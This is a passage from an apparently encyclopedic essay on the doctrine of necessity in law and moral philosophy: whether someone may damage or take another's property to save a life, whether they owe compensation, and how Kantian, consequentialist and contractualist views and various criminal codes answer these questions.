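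Christie and Lee read *Newcomb v. Tisdale*, an 1881 California case, differently. The defendants had cut a levee, they said, to save life and property. Christie counts the decision as one that denied the landowner compensation. Lee describes it more narrowly, as holding that necessity was a possible defence. Lee's reading matches Christie's own account, in which the court said that a jury should have considered the question. The decision still gives Christie some support, because the court treated necessity as a possible answer to a claim for damages.

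*Ruiz v. Forman* (1974) contradicts Christie's earlier statement that the few decisions on the question all deny compensation. A Texas driver swerved onto private land to avoid an oncoming vehicle and did $270 of damage, and the court held the driver liable. Christie replies that the court cited only the Restatement for the privilege and the debt that comes with it, and that Texas law at the time made even accidental trespassers pay. These are good reasons to give the case little weight.

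The European codes do not settle the matter either. Christie cites a French textbook according to which France's highest ordinary court does not seem to require payment for property destroyed to save a life, although commentators still debate the point. He calls the German position unclear, yet section 904, as he quotes it, gives the owner compensation with no exception for cases where a life was at stake.

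The legal evidence therefore supports Feinberg and Coleman less than they suppose. They can still make their moral argument without that evidence, because the argument starts from the belief that the backpacker ought to pay, which Grotius and others held long before 1910.

#### Destroying a thing and using it up

The distinction between destroying and consuming is the hardest part of Christie's position to defend. It implies that the backpacker owes nothing for the window but must pay for the soup. The burnt furniture could fall into either category, since he destroyed it by using it as fuel.

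Christie points out that American law makes the same distinction for governments, which must pay for goods they use in an emergency but not for goods they destroy. Lee finds this rule puzzling, because the owner loses the same thing in both cases. His example is a Caltex oil depot in Manila, which the United States Army destroyed in December 1941 to keep it from the advancing Japanese. The government paid for the fuel and equipment the Army had used, and for the fuel and vehicles it had destroyed, but refused to pay for the ruined depot, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal. Lee is writing about governments, but his objection applies equally to the cabin, whose owner has lost both a window and a tin of soup.

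The argument about the pilot supports a narrower conclusion than Christie draws from it. A bill might distort the pilot's decision if he had to pay it himself, but it is much less likely to if an insurer or the people he saves pay it. A debt can also improve the choice between two equally safe ways of saving someone, because it gives the rescuer a reason to break the cheaper door.

### Other reasons for paying

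A different objection applies to the third step of Thomson's argument, which assumes that a person who has infringed none of the owner's rights owes the owner nothing. People often owe each other money for reasons other than the infringement of a right.

Lee distinguishes several purposes of compensation. It may redress a wrong, as when a trespasser pays damages. It may also relieve someone of a loss that nobody wrongfully caused, as insurance does, and as the maritime rule that spreads the cost of jettisoned cargo does. In other cases payment is part of what makes an act legitimate. A shopper who pays for a loaf is not making amends to the grocer, because she would wrong him only if she left without paying. Lee thinks that eminent domain resembles this sale, except that the owner has no choice. The government has a strong enough reason to impose the loss, and it acts wrongly only if it fails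 to pay.

American restitution law provides a further reason for the debt, since it requires a person who has been unjustly enriched at another's expense to give back what he gained. The backpacker used three days' worth of the owner's food and fuel, so he could owe their value whether or not the owner had a right to keep him out.

Thomson could reply that these explanations bring the owner's right back in, because we think it unfair to leave the cabin's owner with the cost on the grounds that the window and the food were his. But this shows only that ownership gives him a claim to their value, not that he still had a right to exclude the backpacker during the blizzard. Someone who thinks need limits ownership could accept the claim and deny the right, as Klimchuk's reading of Grotius allows.

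The debt is therefore weaker evidence than Thomson believes. Feinberg's remarks about gratitude and regret support her view better. If the backpacker left the exact price of everything on the table and walked away without a note, most people would feel that he had left something undone, even though a shopper who has paid for a loaf has no reason to apologise to the grocer. An infringed right explains this difference. Yet Shafer-Landau would say that the owner's interests deserve acknowledgement even where no right protects them, so the feeling favours Thomson's view without proving it.

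### When the rescuer and the person saved are different people

In the cabin case, the same man breaks the window, benefits from breaking it and has to pay for it. In the office case, the passer-by breaks the door but the visitor benefits, so the reason the landlord is owed payment affects who has to pay him.

| Reason for paying the landlord | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Someone infringed his right | The passer-by who broke the door |
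| Someone benefited at his expense | The visitor |
| One person should not bear such a loss alone | An insurer or a public fund |
| Someone was at fault for the danger | Whoever caused the visitor's collapse, if anyone did |

Thomson and the 1965 Restatement both make the rescuer pay. Section 904 lets the owner demand compensation but does not specify from whom, and German lawyers have argued both for the person who acted and for the person saved. Charging the passer-by is simpler for the landlord, because he can easily find out who broke his door, whereas it may be hard to establish who was in danger or how much the passer-by helped. The argument for charging the visitor is that he benefited, and that a rescuer who has to pay may decide not to help next time. The two answers are compatible if the passer-by pays the landlord and then recovers the money from the visitor, but she bears the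 loss if the visitor dies or has no money.

Some lawyers who accept a debt in other cases make an exception for rescuers. Christie reports that Francis Bohlen, who wrote a well-known article on the incomplete privilege in 1926, thought a person who destroys property to save other people's lives owes nothing. Robert Keeton, who generally supported the Restatement's position, also doubted that such a person must pay. Christie cites Ernest Weinrib's description of a similar distinction in Jewish law. The Talmud requires payment from someone who destroys another's property to save himself but exempts someone who does so to save others, although strict law would make the rescuer pay too.

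This exception is hard to reconcile with Thomson's argument. If the landlord has a right that nobody break his door, the passer-by infringes it as much as the visitor would by breaking it himself. A defender of the exception has to say either that the passer-by infringes the right without owing a debt, which Thomson's remarks about the trolley driver allow, or that the visitor owes it because she acted for him.

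### A taker who cannot pay

Suppose Hal has no money and little prospect of earning any. If Coleman's condition means that Hal must actually pay, he may not take the insulin, while a richer diabetic in the same danger may. Few people would accept that a person's permission to save his life depends on his wealth. The condition is more plausible if Hal needs only to be willing to pay when he can, since his poverty then delays the payment without making the taking wrong. The judges in *Vincent* said something similar about the starving man.

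Lee separates two questions that people tend to confuse when they speak of "necessity", namely whether someone had to destroy the property and whether he is unable to pay for it afterwards. The backpacker broke the window in January because of a blizzard, but he would need a further reason, which might be poverty, to leave the bill unpaid in June. Lee argues that a government whose ability to pay is gravely limited after an emergency still owes something, but less than the full value. Article 2045 of the Italian Civil Code lets a judge set a fair indemnity, so courts can reach a similar result between private people.

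Partial payment leaves the owner with the rest of the loss. This may be acceptable if Carla is wealthy, but she may be almost as poor as Hal, and replacing the dose may take money she needs for food. If what Hal owes is treated as a debt, a relative, an insurer or a public fund could pay it for him, which would protect them both.

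## The view that the rule stands and the breach is at most excused

Unlike the two views described so far, a third view does not let the backpacker break the window. It holds that the owner has the same right to the cabin in a blizzard as in good weather, so a stranger who breaks in acts wrongly, even if it would be unfair to punish him. This gives simple answers to the four questions about necessity. The backpacker may not enter, so he cannot have a duty to enter. The owner may keep him out, and the backpacker must pay for the damage as any trespasser would.

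The view is harsh, but there is a good argument for it. Ownership lets people decide what to do with their things without first proving that their plans matter more than somebody else's. If need could override an owner's decision, what he owned would depend on how badly off other people were. Writers who think someone caught in a blizzard may use another person's property without permission also have trouble explaining why someone who is chronically hungry may not. This view avoids that problem because it holds that need never limits ownership.

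### Kant's drowning sailor

Immanuel Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) contains the classic attack on the "alleged" right of necessity. After a shipwreck, a sailor has saved himself on a plank that can carry only one man, and a second sailor pushes him off to avoid drowning. The first sailor was doing him no harm, so Kant holds that the second had no right to use force. Yet Kant thinks no penal law could sensibly assign the second sailor the death penalty, because he is certain to drown if he holds back, whereas a court might never convict him. Kant concludes that the sailor is culpable but not punishable, and accuses jurists of assuming that he acted lawfully because he cannot be punished.

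Messner-Kreuzbauer (2024), in *Tracing the Permission to Act in Necessity in the Germanic Tradition*, cites the passage as a direct objection to any legal entitlement to act from necessity, an entitlement that the Germanic tradition does grant. Klimchuk notes in *Necessity, Deterrence, and Standing* (2002) that the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, who disagreed with Kant about most of law and politics, agreed with him that a wrongdoer facing death should not be punished, because even the threat of execution could not make her obey.

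Kant's plank example sets one life against another, and the view that killing is not permitted in such cases has wide support. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a cabin boy to eat him. Thomson would let a rescuer break open a box but not kill its owner. Kant's example therefore does not settle whether he should permit someone to break a window to save a life.

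### From the plank to the cabin

Arthur Ripstein, a leading interpreter of Kant's legal philosophy, applied the argument to the cabin in *In Extremis* (2005), and Newhouse (2023) sets out Ripstein's reasoning in *Legal Obligation, Criminal Wrongdoing, and Necessity*. For a Kantian, rights protect people's independence from each other's choices and do not guarantee that anyone will survive. The hiker therefore has no right to life that could outweigh the owner's right to the cabin. He also may not use force against the owner's property, because force is rightful only against someone who obstructs another person's freedom, and the owner obstructs nobody. Kant also denied that rights and duties can conflict, which rules out Thomson's idea that a person can justifiably infringe a right.

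Ripstein concludes that the hiker wrongs the owner but has an excuse, because no threat of punishment could have guided him. The excuse applies only to the hiker and does not change anyone else's rights.

Ripstein, quoted in Marshall's *Life or Death on a Plank*, also argues that if the hiker were justified, the owner's title to use his own things would be subject to another person's needs, and the owner would become a mere means to that person's purposes. Marshall finds this hard to accept because no recognisably human life is free of other people's needs. She also doubts the premise about deterrence. A sailor might think it worse to die as a punished criminal than to drown, because execution is shameful, and it is not obvious that the law may appeal only to fear. Even if Ripstein is right about threats, she thinks he has shown something different from what he claims. If the law can give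 a person no reason to act one way or the other, it does not govern his choice and has no basis for calling him culpable.

#### A Kantian who lets the hiker in

Newhouse objects that Ripstein's view implies the freezing hiker is morally obliged to die outside, because Kant counted legal duties as moral ones. She thinks Ripstein's mistake was to assume at the outset, without argument, that the hiker violates the owner's right.

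Newhouse's own argument distinguishes rights over one's body from rights over property such as a cabin. Kant held that everyone has an innate right not to suffer physical force, which does not depend on any statute. The sailor violates that right even though no court could usefully threaten him. Property rights, by contrast, require a state. On Newhouse's reading, lawmakers can create a new duty only by giving everyone a decisive reason to obey it, usually by threatening a loss of freedom. No punishment can leave the hiker with less freedom than death would, so the law creates no duty for him to stay out of the cabin. He keeps the liberty he would have had if there were no property. Kant also placed the burden of proof on whoever claims an acquired right, which here is the cabin's owner.

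Newhouse thus starts from Kant and reaches a conclusion close to Grotius's. Her argument relies on a contested theory of what makes a law binding, but it shows that a person can accept everything Kant wrote about the sailor and still hold that the hiker may enter the cabin.

### Homeless families and public order

English judges had a more practical reason for refusing the exception in *Southwark London Borough Council v Williams*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1971. According to LawTeacher's *Southwark London Borough Council v Williams* (2019), the defendants had been forced out of their lodgings, and a squatters' association helped them move into empty houses in an orderly way. The council owned hundreds of these houses and was holding them for redevelopment to house people on its waiting list. It sued to recover the occupied houses, and the squatters pleaded necessity.

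The court ordered the squatters out. Lord Denning, the presiding judge, argued that if hunger excused stealing, all kinds of disorder would follow, and that if homelessness excused trespass, nobody's house would be safe. He wrote that necessity "would open a door which no man could shut" (quoted in Case Judgments' *Southwark LBC v Williams*). The council had a statutory duty to help people without homes, but the judges held that the squatters had to enforce it through official channels. They also thought that how to use the empty houses was a political decision. The families on the waiting list needed homes too, and they had not moved into empty houses without permission.

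The ruling is narrower than Denning's warning suggests. The judges described the squatters' plight as "an obstinate and longstanding state of affairs" rather than an immediate threat. Denning accepted, citing *Mouse's Case*, that the law allows people to encroach on private property to save life when the danger is great and imminent. The backpacker faces such danger and, unlike the squatters, has no housing office to apply to. *Southwark* is therefore good authority against Mancilla's extension of the right of necessity to chronic poverty, but not against the exception for emergencies.

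### Canada's excuse

The best-known judicial defence of the excuse theory is the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *R. v. Perka, Nelson, Hines and Johnson* (1984). A ship carrying marijuana from Colombia to Alaska developed mechanical trouble in bad weather, headed for the Canadian coast and ran aground. The captain feared it would capsize and had the cargo taken ashore, where the police seized it. A jury acquitted the crew of importing the drug, but the Supreme Court upheld an order for a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury to consider whether the crew had any reasonable legal alternative.

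In *Perka v The Queen*, Justice Brian Dickson, writing for four of the five judges, held that necessity could only be an excuse. He gave the example of a lost alpinist who breaks into a cabin when he is about to freeze. The alpinist could physically refrain, but Dickson described such an act as "remorselessly compelled by normal human instincts". The act is wrong, but the law excuses it because the alpinist had no realistic choice.

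The legal scholar Donald Galloway, in *Necessity as a Justification*, identifies two reasons why Dickson rejected necessity as a justification. Dickson thought that judges should not second-guess the legislature's policies behind criminal prohibitions, and that no legal system can let people break a law whenever they think it conflicts with a higher value. An excuse seemed to avoid both problems, since a judge can pity the alpinist without approving of what he did.

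Dickson's excuse is more generous than many justifications in one respect. The court held that the smugglers could plead necessity even if they were already breaking Canadian law when the storm struck, whereas most American jurisdictions deny the defence to people who were criminally at fault for the emergency. The excuse is otherwise strict. The danger must be clear and imminent, obeying the law must be demonstrably impossible, and the harm done must be less than the harm avoided.

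Galloway finds the last two conditions hard to combine. If the alpinist could not have obeyed the law, it seems pointless to ask whether obeying would have been worse. Dickson included the comparison because of an example from the criminal lawyer George Fletcher, in which someone threatens to break a man's finger unless he blows up a city. Nobody would excuse him for giving in. Galloway explains that we expect people to resist such a threat when so much is at stake, but do not expect the alpinist to freeze rather than break a window. This is a judgement about how people ought to act, which the appeal to instinct was meant to avoid.

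### Judging one's own emergency

Three practical arguments support the strict rule: people judge their own emergencies badly, an exception spreads once courts allow it, and officials can show mercy afterwards. People judge badly because a frightened man cares more about his life than about a stranger's window, and nobody is there to point out the shelter down the road. The experience of countries that recognise a justification helps to test these three arguments.

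However, a person who claims a justification is not the final judge of whether it applies. Under section 904 of the German Civil Code, a court decides afterwards whether the danger was present and the damage proportionate. The American Restatement protects people who act on a mistaken belief only if the mistake was reasonable. Galloway notes that criminal courts do not acquit people merely because they believed their conduct was legal, and he sees no reason why a defence of justification should be different.

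An excuse needs the same review. The Canadian jury had to decide whether the smugglers had a lawful way out, which is much the same question as whether a break-in was a last resort. Galloway adds that judges would probably disagree about what counts as a "normal instinct" at least as much as about whether someone was right to steal a fire extinguisher to put out a fire. People under the greatest pressure have the best claim to an excuse, but they are also the most likely to misjudge the danger. That risk is a good reason for strict conditions, whatever the defence is called.

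### Whether the exception spreads

Denning's fear that the exception would spread has some support. The Max Planck Society's *Should Climate Activists be Punished as Common Offenders?* reports that courts in the United States, Switzerland, France and Germany acquitted climate protesters on grounds of necessity over five years, although that defence had seemed completely closed to them. The protesters broke minor laws to press governments to act on a danger that threatens everyone, rather than to escape a danger directly, as someone sheltering from a storm would. Other protesters could use the same argument for other causes.

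Yet higher courts later reversed some of these acquittals, and courts have kept the exception narrow in the cases closest to *Southwark*. Criminal courts in continental Europe commonly refuse it to people who occupy empty homes because a public housing system exists. Italian courts have rejected pleas of general poverty, even though Ostriakov won his case. These courts could refuse the defence because the danger was not immediate or the defendant had another remedy, without denying that necessity can justify an act.

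A subtler version of the worry is that a court that justifies one break-in tells the next hiker that he may do the same. An excuse, on Ripstein's account, applies only to the person who receives it. But courts follow precedent on excuses too, so once Dickson had used the alpinist as his example, any Canadian climber could expect an acquittal in the same circumstances.

### Mercy afterwards

Even if the law forbids every break-in, officials can be lenient. A prosecutor can decline to charge the backpacker, and a judge can impose a nominal sentence. In *Punishing the Last Citizens?*, Coca Vila (2025) similarly proposes denying climate activists the defence of necessity but treating their political motives and willingness to accept responsibility as reasons for a lighter punishment.

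Kant would have been uneasy about relying on mercy. Mertens (2017), in *Emergencies and criminal law*, notes that Kant's official view allowed a ruler to pardon only crimes against the ruler himself, although Kant made an exception when there were very many criminals. The window belongs to a private owner, so the backpacker would not qualify for a pardon.

Mercy is also unreliable. The lower courts sentenced Ostriakov to prison over a few groceries, and he escaped punishment only because Italian law recognised necessity as a defence. A hiker who cannot predict whether officials will be lenient may obey the rule and freeze. If leniency is predictable, it is close to a permission.

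The greater difficulty is that leniency from a prosecutor or sentencing judge does not help a person who needs a legal claim of her own. The girl in *Rossi v. Del Duca* was suing the landowner, and if the law had only excused her entry, she would still have been a trespasser and had no remedy. The family in *Ploof v. Putnam* likewise needed a right to tie up at the dock in order to sue its owner.

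### The calm rescuer

Galloway's main objection to the excuse theory concerns people who save someone else. Suppose the alpinist is in no danger himself and breaks into the cabin to get help for another climber. Dickson clearly meant his theory to cover this case, but it excuses the act only if instinct compelled it. If instinct did compel it, there is little reason to praise the alpinist, since he could not realistically have done otherwise. If he thought about it and chose to help, he deserves praise but seems to lose his excuse, as do Thomson's calm rescuers.

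The Kantian theories have a similar problem. A passer-by outside the office building will not die if she leaves the door alone, so the threat of a fine gives her a reason to obey. Ripstein's argument about deterrence therefore does not excuse her as it stands. Newhouse's argument also depends on the hiker facing death, so it does not obviously free the passer-by from the duty to stay out.

Ripstein extends the excuse to some rescuers. He argues that a parent who breaks the law to save his child acts as the child's agent. Because the parent is obliged to act for the child, the law must treat his act as the child's own, and the child's excuse passes to him. Marshall replies that this seems to turn the parent into a means to the child's ends, which Ripstein's account of independence was meant to prevent. Even if Ripstein is right, his argument doesn't cover the passer-by, who has no such obligation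 to the visitor.

Justice Bertha Wilson, who wrote separately in *Perka*, would allow a justification where two legal duties conflict, as when a parent can save her drowning child only by stealing a life jacket. If the drowning person is a stranger, the theft may deserve praise and no punishment, but it is still culpable. In the office case, her view could justify a guard with a legal duty to protect the visitor, but not a passer-by who did the same thing. Galloway finds it bizarre to call a praiseworthy act culpable. He also thinks Wilson reads too much into the lack of a general duty to rescue strangers, since legislators may have seen value in rescue and still left people free to pursue their own lives.

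The best reply on behalf of the excuse theory drops the idea of an irresistible urge. In a passage quoted in a Nova Scotia court decision, Dickson called the excused act "normatively" involuntary, meaning that the test is how much resistance society can fairly expect. The excuse can then cover altruism as well as self-preservation. The defendant in the Nova Scotia case, Mr Pleau, relied on the same defence after driving an injured companion to hospital while impaired. On this reading, even a calm passer-by has an excuse if it would be unreasonable to expect a decent person to leave the visitor on the floor.

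This covers the calm rescuer, but it makes her excuse look much like a justification. If nobody can reasonably expect her to leave the door alone, it is hard to say what she did wrong. A defender of the view can answer that she still wronged the landlord, because what a court may fairly demand of her is separate from what he must put up with. That answer is consistent, but it implies that if the landlord were standing in the lobby, he could lawfully hold the door shut against her while the visitor died.

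## The view that the smaller harm, or what owners would accept, decides

If the landlord held the door shut while the visitor died, he would be protecting a door instead of a life. Consequentialists, who judge acts or rules by their results, think this comparison is enough to condemn him. Contractualists ask whether he could justify to the visitor a rule that allowed it. Each group applies its own test to promises, lies and injuries too, so neither needs a special theory of ownership to explain the exception.

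### Mill on stealing as a duty

John Stuart Mill discusses the exception in the last chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861). Utilitarians are consequentialists who care about well-being and count everyone's equally. Mill thought the rules of justice protect the most important part of well-being, security from one another. If people did not generally obey these rules, he wrote, everyone would see everyone else as a probable enemy.

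Yet Mill thought another social duty could outweigh any of these rules in a particular case. He wrote that to save a life, it "may not only be allowable, but a duty" to steal the necessary food or medicine or take it by force, or to kidnap the only qualified doctor and make him treat the patient. Mill would not have objected to the 1934 American rule that let an injured man commandeer an unwilling driver, which Christie condemned as permission to kidnap.

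Mill also observed that people seldom describe such cases by saying that justice was overridden by something more important. They say instead that what is usually just was not just in this case, which saves them from having to praise an injustice. Mill called this a useful accommodation of language. Shafer-Landau and Thomson disagree about whether the owner's right contains an exception or the backpacker justifiably infringes it. For Mill, the answer matters little, because social utility decides what the backpacker may do either way.

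### Counting the effect on owners

Mill's passage leaves open whether people should weigh each theft separately or follow a general rule about theft. Act consequentialists hold that an act is wrong if some available alternative would have produced more good. On this test the backpacker may clearly break in, since his death would be far worse than the loss of a window, some food and some furniture. An act consequentialist must also count any harm to other owners' sense of security, but one break-in at a remote cabin would do very little such harm. Whether the backpacker should compensate the owner depends on where the money would do more good, so a poor backpacker might owe a rich owner nothing.

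The same test also permits taking property when the need is much less urgent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) describes a place with freezing winters where one person has ten coats and another has none. Giving one of the coats to the second person would probably help him more than it would harm the first. The example is about how a society should distribute its resources, but a thief could make the same calculation before taking a coat. A later edition of *Rule Consequentialism* argues that stealing can be wrong even when it produces slightly more good than not stealing.

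Few act consequentialists want people to decide in this way. *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (Hooker 2020) explains why in terms of an act's expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An act with a 40 per cent chance of doing 5 units of good and a 60 per cent chance of doing 3 units of harm has an expected value of 2 minus 1.8, or 0.2. People often lack the information for this calculation, make mistakes when they are in a hurry, and underestimate the harm they do to others. Hooker also argues that if everyone knew that others would steal whenever the calculation favoured it, people would spend much of their time and money guarding their property. Philosophers disagree about this prediction. The 2003 entry names three who expect trust to break down and two, Singer and Lewis, who do not.

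Most act consequentialists therefore recommend ordinary rules such as "don't steal" as guides, but still judge each act by its results. Oddly, a backpacker who obeys the rule and freezes outside the cabin may have followed the best available guide and still have done the wrong thing.

Rule consequentialists avoid this conflict by using rules for both purposes. In their view an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best expected consequences if people generally accepted them. For the cabin, they could compare three rules:

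- Nobody may enter without the owner's consent.
- Anyone may enter whenever doing so produces more good than harm.
- Anyone may enter to escape death or serious injury if there is no other way, but must pay for the damage.

Under the first rule, owners are secure, but occasionally someone freezes beside an empty cabin. The second rule would create the distrust that Hooker describes. Under the third, owners occasionally lose a window, but everyone who walks in the mountains, including the owners, has a refuge in an emergency. The third rule also justifies the debt without relying on an infringed right, because the prospect of payment gives owners less reason to empty their cabins or bar the windows and encourages hikers to carry a tent.

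These are guesses about behaviour, but they are plausible when emergencies are rare. They become less plausible as the number of takers grows, because each break-in gives owners more reason to guard what they have. A rule consequentialist can therefore accept the backpacker's exception and still hesitate over Mancilla's extension of it to chronic poverty. People who base the exception on need alone find it hard to make that distinction. However, the comparison could also favour the extension in a society where many people would otherwise starve.

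Critics have argued that a rule consequentialist should keep adding exceptions as long as each one does some good, until the third rule turns into the second. The reply is that complicated rules take more time and effort to teach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two moral codes. Once people accept them, the simple code is worth *n* and the complicated one *n* + 5. Subtracting the burden of teaching, which is 1 for the simple code and 7 for the complicated one, leaves *n* − 1 and *n* − 2, so the simple code is better. An exception for mortal danger is short enough to teach easily, but a long list of lesser emergencies may not be.

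Hooker's own version of the theory covers emergencies with a single overriding clause requiring people to prevent disasters. In *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, Woollard (2022) argues that there is sometimes no definite answer to whether an outcome is bad enough to justify breaking a particular rule, and she counts this in the theory's favour. Breaking a window to save a life is hardly such a case, but breaking into a closed pharmacy to get painkillers for a broken wrist might be.

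### Two criminal codes applied to the cabin

The American Law Institute, which also publishes the Restatements, completed its Model Penal Code in 1962 as a draft for state legislatures to adopt or adapt. Most states now recognise a similar defence to the one in section 3.02, headed "choice of evils". It justifies conduct that would otherwise be a crime under four conditions:

1. The person believes that the conduct is necessary to avoid a harm or evil to himself or someone else.
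2. That harm is greater than the one that the law he breaks is meant to prevent.
3. No other provision deals specifically with the situation.
4. The legislature has not plainly ruled the defence out.

The backpacker satisfies the first condition if he honestly believes that he will freeze outside. A judge or jury, not the backpacker, decides which harm was greater for the second condition. His death would plainly be a greater harm than those that laws against trespass and property damage are meant to prevent. The third and fourth conditions pose a problem only if the state has a special law about mountain cabins. Once there is some evidence for the defence, the prosecution must disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt.

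Section 3.02 also takes fault into account, and it draws finer distinctions than a rule that denies the defence to anyone who helped to cause the danger. If the backpacker knew about a storm warning and recklessly ignored it, he loses the defence against any charge for which recklessness is enough, including reckless damage to property, which is a crime under the Code. If he carelessly forgot to check the forecast, he was only negligent, and he keeps the defence against a charge of reckless damage. The same distinction applies to people who misjudge an emergency. A passer-by who honestly mistakes the sleeping cleaner for a dying visitor is justified in breaking the door, though she could face a charge if her mistake was reckless.

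Section 3.01 does not affect civil claims, so the cabin's owner can still sue for the price of his window after an acquittal. The Code does not settle the dispute between Feinberg and Christie about whether the backpacker must pay.

State legislatures have changed the draft in different ways. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils* keeps most of its wording but requires the harm to be "imminent", which section 3.02 does not. Hawaii's courts have also had to decide whose lives count, and one held that a dolphin is not "another" under the statute. Delaware's statute, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Justification — Choice of evils*, covers only emergency measures against an imminent injury that arose through no fault of the defendant. The need to avoid that injury must "clearly outweigh" the need to avoid the injury that the broken law is meant to prevent.

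Section 34 of the German Criminal Code also makes an act lawful only if the interest it protects "substantially outweighs" the one it harms. A court weighing the two takes into account how great the danger to each was. The danger must be present and must threaten life, limb, liberty, honour, property or another legal interest. The act must be an adequate means of averting it, and there must be no other way to do so.

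| Provision | Required balance | Required danger |
|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code, section 3.02 | The harm avoided is greater | Need not be imminent |
| Hawaii | The harm avoided is greater | Imminent |
| Delaware | Avoiding the injury clearly outweighs | Imminent |
| German Criminal Code, section 34 | The protected interest substantially outweighs | Present |

The backpacker meets the German conditions too, but he has to meet them for each thing he damages. If there is dry firewood in the shed, he may not burn the dining table. German lawyers usually apply section 904 of the Civil Code to such damage because it deals specifically with other people's property, and it gives the same result here.

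The last requirement is that the means be adequate, so a court cannot rely on the comparison of harms alone. The usual example is a patient who will die without a rare type of blood. A forced donation would do the donor little harm, but most German commentators deny that section 34 justifies it. Mill's remark about the kidnapped doctor suggests he would have been more willing to allow it. For property, the requirement matters mainly where the law provides an orderly procedure, such as the housing office the *Southwark* squatters could have used.

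German law recognises necessity both as a justification and as an excuse, whereas Canada's Supreme Court accepted it only as an excuse in *Perka*. Section 35 excuses a person who acts unlawfully to save their own life, limb or liberty, or that of a relative or someone close to them. A passer-by who breaks a door to save a stranger could not rely on section 35, but section 34 covers danger to anyone and would make the break-in lawful. Galloway's calm rescuer, who was a problem for the excuse theory, is therefore an easy case in Germany.

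### What a clear imbalance adds

Cohan describes American necessity as requiring only that the interest protected be worth at least as much as the interest invaded. He also cites a federal court that called necessity a "utilitarian defense" aimed at maximising social welfare. Taken literally, the standard Cohan describes would let a man burn his neighbour's chair to save his own identical one. Even the Model Penal Code, which requires the harm avoided to be greater than the harm caused, seems at first to give the coat thief a defence.

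Requiring a clear imbalance excludes both. The requirement allows for error, since people who take things tend to exaggerate their own need, and a small apparent gain may really be a loss. It also allows for the insecurity that takings cause among other owners, which is easy to overlook in a single case. The Model Penal Code can account for this insecurity in another way, because it compares the harm avoided with the harm the broken law is meant to prevent. A law against theft protects everyone's confidence that they can keep their things, as well as this owner's coat.

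The third reason is that an owner should not have to give up his plans whenever somebody else has a slightly better use for his things. A consequentialist can accept the first two reasons as grounds for a good rule, but the third gives the owner's decision weight beyond the harm he suffers if others ignore it. Anyone who relies on it has mostly returned to Thomson's view that property rights have some stringency but can be outweighed by a threat to someone's life.

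The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-302* shows how easily lawyers switch between the two standards. The statute requires the harm avoided to be greater than the harm caused, but the commentary says the defence covers people who avoid a harm that "far outweighed" the one they caused. Its example is someone who drives at night without proper lights to get help with a fire.

If the visitor is certainly dying, saving him justifies breaking a door by any of these standards. The margin between the two harms matters more when the danger is uncertain. The commentary argues that people in an emergency can act only on probabilities, since nobody can be certain that a raised knife will come down. Under Section 34, courts must likewise consider the degree of danger, but neither text gives a minimum probability of harm.

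### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon set out the best-known contractualist test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under this test, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement. To apply it, one compares the objections each affected person could raise against a principle with the objections to the alternatives.

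If a principle forbids anyone to enter a cabin without the owner's consent, even to stay alive, the freezing hiker can object that he would die. If a second principle lets him in when he has no alternative and pays for the damage, the owner can object that he may come back to a broken window and have to arrange a repair. The owner's objection is much weaker than the hiker's, so the hiker can reasonably reject the first principle, but the owner cannot reasonably reject the second.

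The same method helps decide who pays. If the hiker can afford the window, the owner can reasonably reject a principle that leaves him with the bill, since making the hiker pay would protect the hiker's life equally well. If the hiker has no money, the hiker can reject a principle that lets him in only if he pays immediately. This is close to the view that Hal, who takes Carla's insulin, need only be willing to pay when he can.

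Scanlon differs from consequentialists mainly in refusing to add up small complaints from different people. In his example, a technician is trapped in a television transmitter, suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many viewers there are, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as his. By the same reasoning, a thousand owners who each feel slightly less secure could not together outweigh one freezing hiker, though a consequentialist has to admit that some large enough number of owners could.

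If owners' losses never add up, the exception is more robust, but it is harder to explain why a society making rules for large numbers of people may refuse an exception that would save very few lives and cause enormous total losses. Contractualists usually answer that people accept small risks for the sake of ordinary benefits, but they disagree about whether to compare people's complaints before or after anyone knows who will be in danger.

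### What the owner would have said

A simpler argument from agreement rests only on what the people involved would accept. Most owners would accept a broken window to save a life if someone could reach them to ask, especially if they expected to be repaid. So the backpacker does roughly what the owner would have told him to do. Grotius made a similar argument about the people who first divided up the earth. Psychologists have tested whether people judge rule-breaking by what the parties would agree to.

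The Model Penal Code's provision on criminal trespass gives this idea some legal force. A person has a defence if he reasonably believed the owner would have let him enter. The backpacker could plead this defence as well as the choice of evils, and it would not require him to prove that one harm outweighed another.

Ronald Dworkin objected to arguments of this kind that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Even if I would have sold you my car for a fair price last week, you may not take it today and leave the money. His objection is less damaging when nobody can ask the owner and waiting would be disastrous. Surgeons operate on unconscious patients, assuming they would agree, and a neighbour may break into a flooded flat to turn off the water. But the patient and the flat's owner benefit from these actions, whereas the cabin's owner does not, so the backpacker has to assume that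 the owner is generous as well as sensible.

Suppose now that the backpacker has a phone signal and calls the owner, who says no. The argument then depends on whose consent matters:

- If it is this owner's, his refusal is much better evidence than a guess about what he would have said. The backpacker must stay outside, and his life depends on whether he happened to find a kind man's cabin.
- If it is a reasonable owner's, the backpacker may enter despite the refusal. But then nobody's consent justifies the entry. The justification is that refusing was unreasonable, which is what Scanlon's test was meant to establish.

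A defender could accept the second answer and still give the refusal some weight as information. The owner may know that the roof is about to collapse, or that his dead daughter made the only furniture left in the cabin. Thomson's unease about taking the drug from an owner who refuses fits this reading, but her verdict on the toothpick does not. Hypothetical consent is therefore most useful when the owner is absent, and for working out which damage an owner would mind least, such as breaking a side window rather than the carved front door.

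### When the permission becomes a duty

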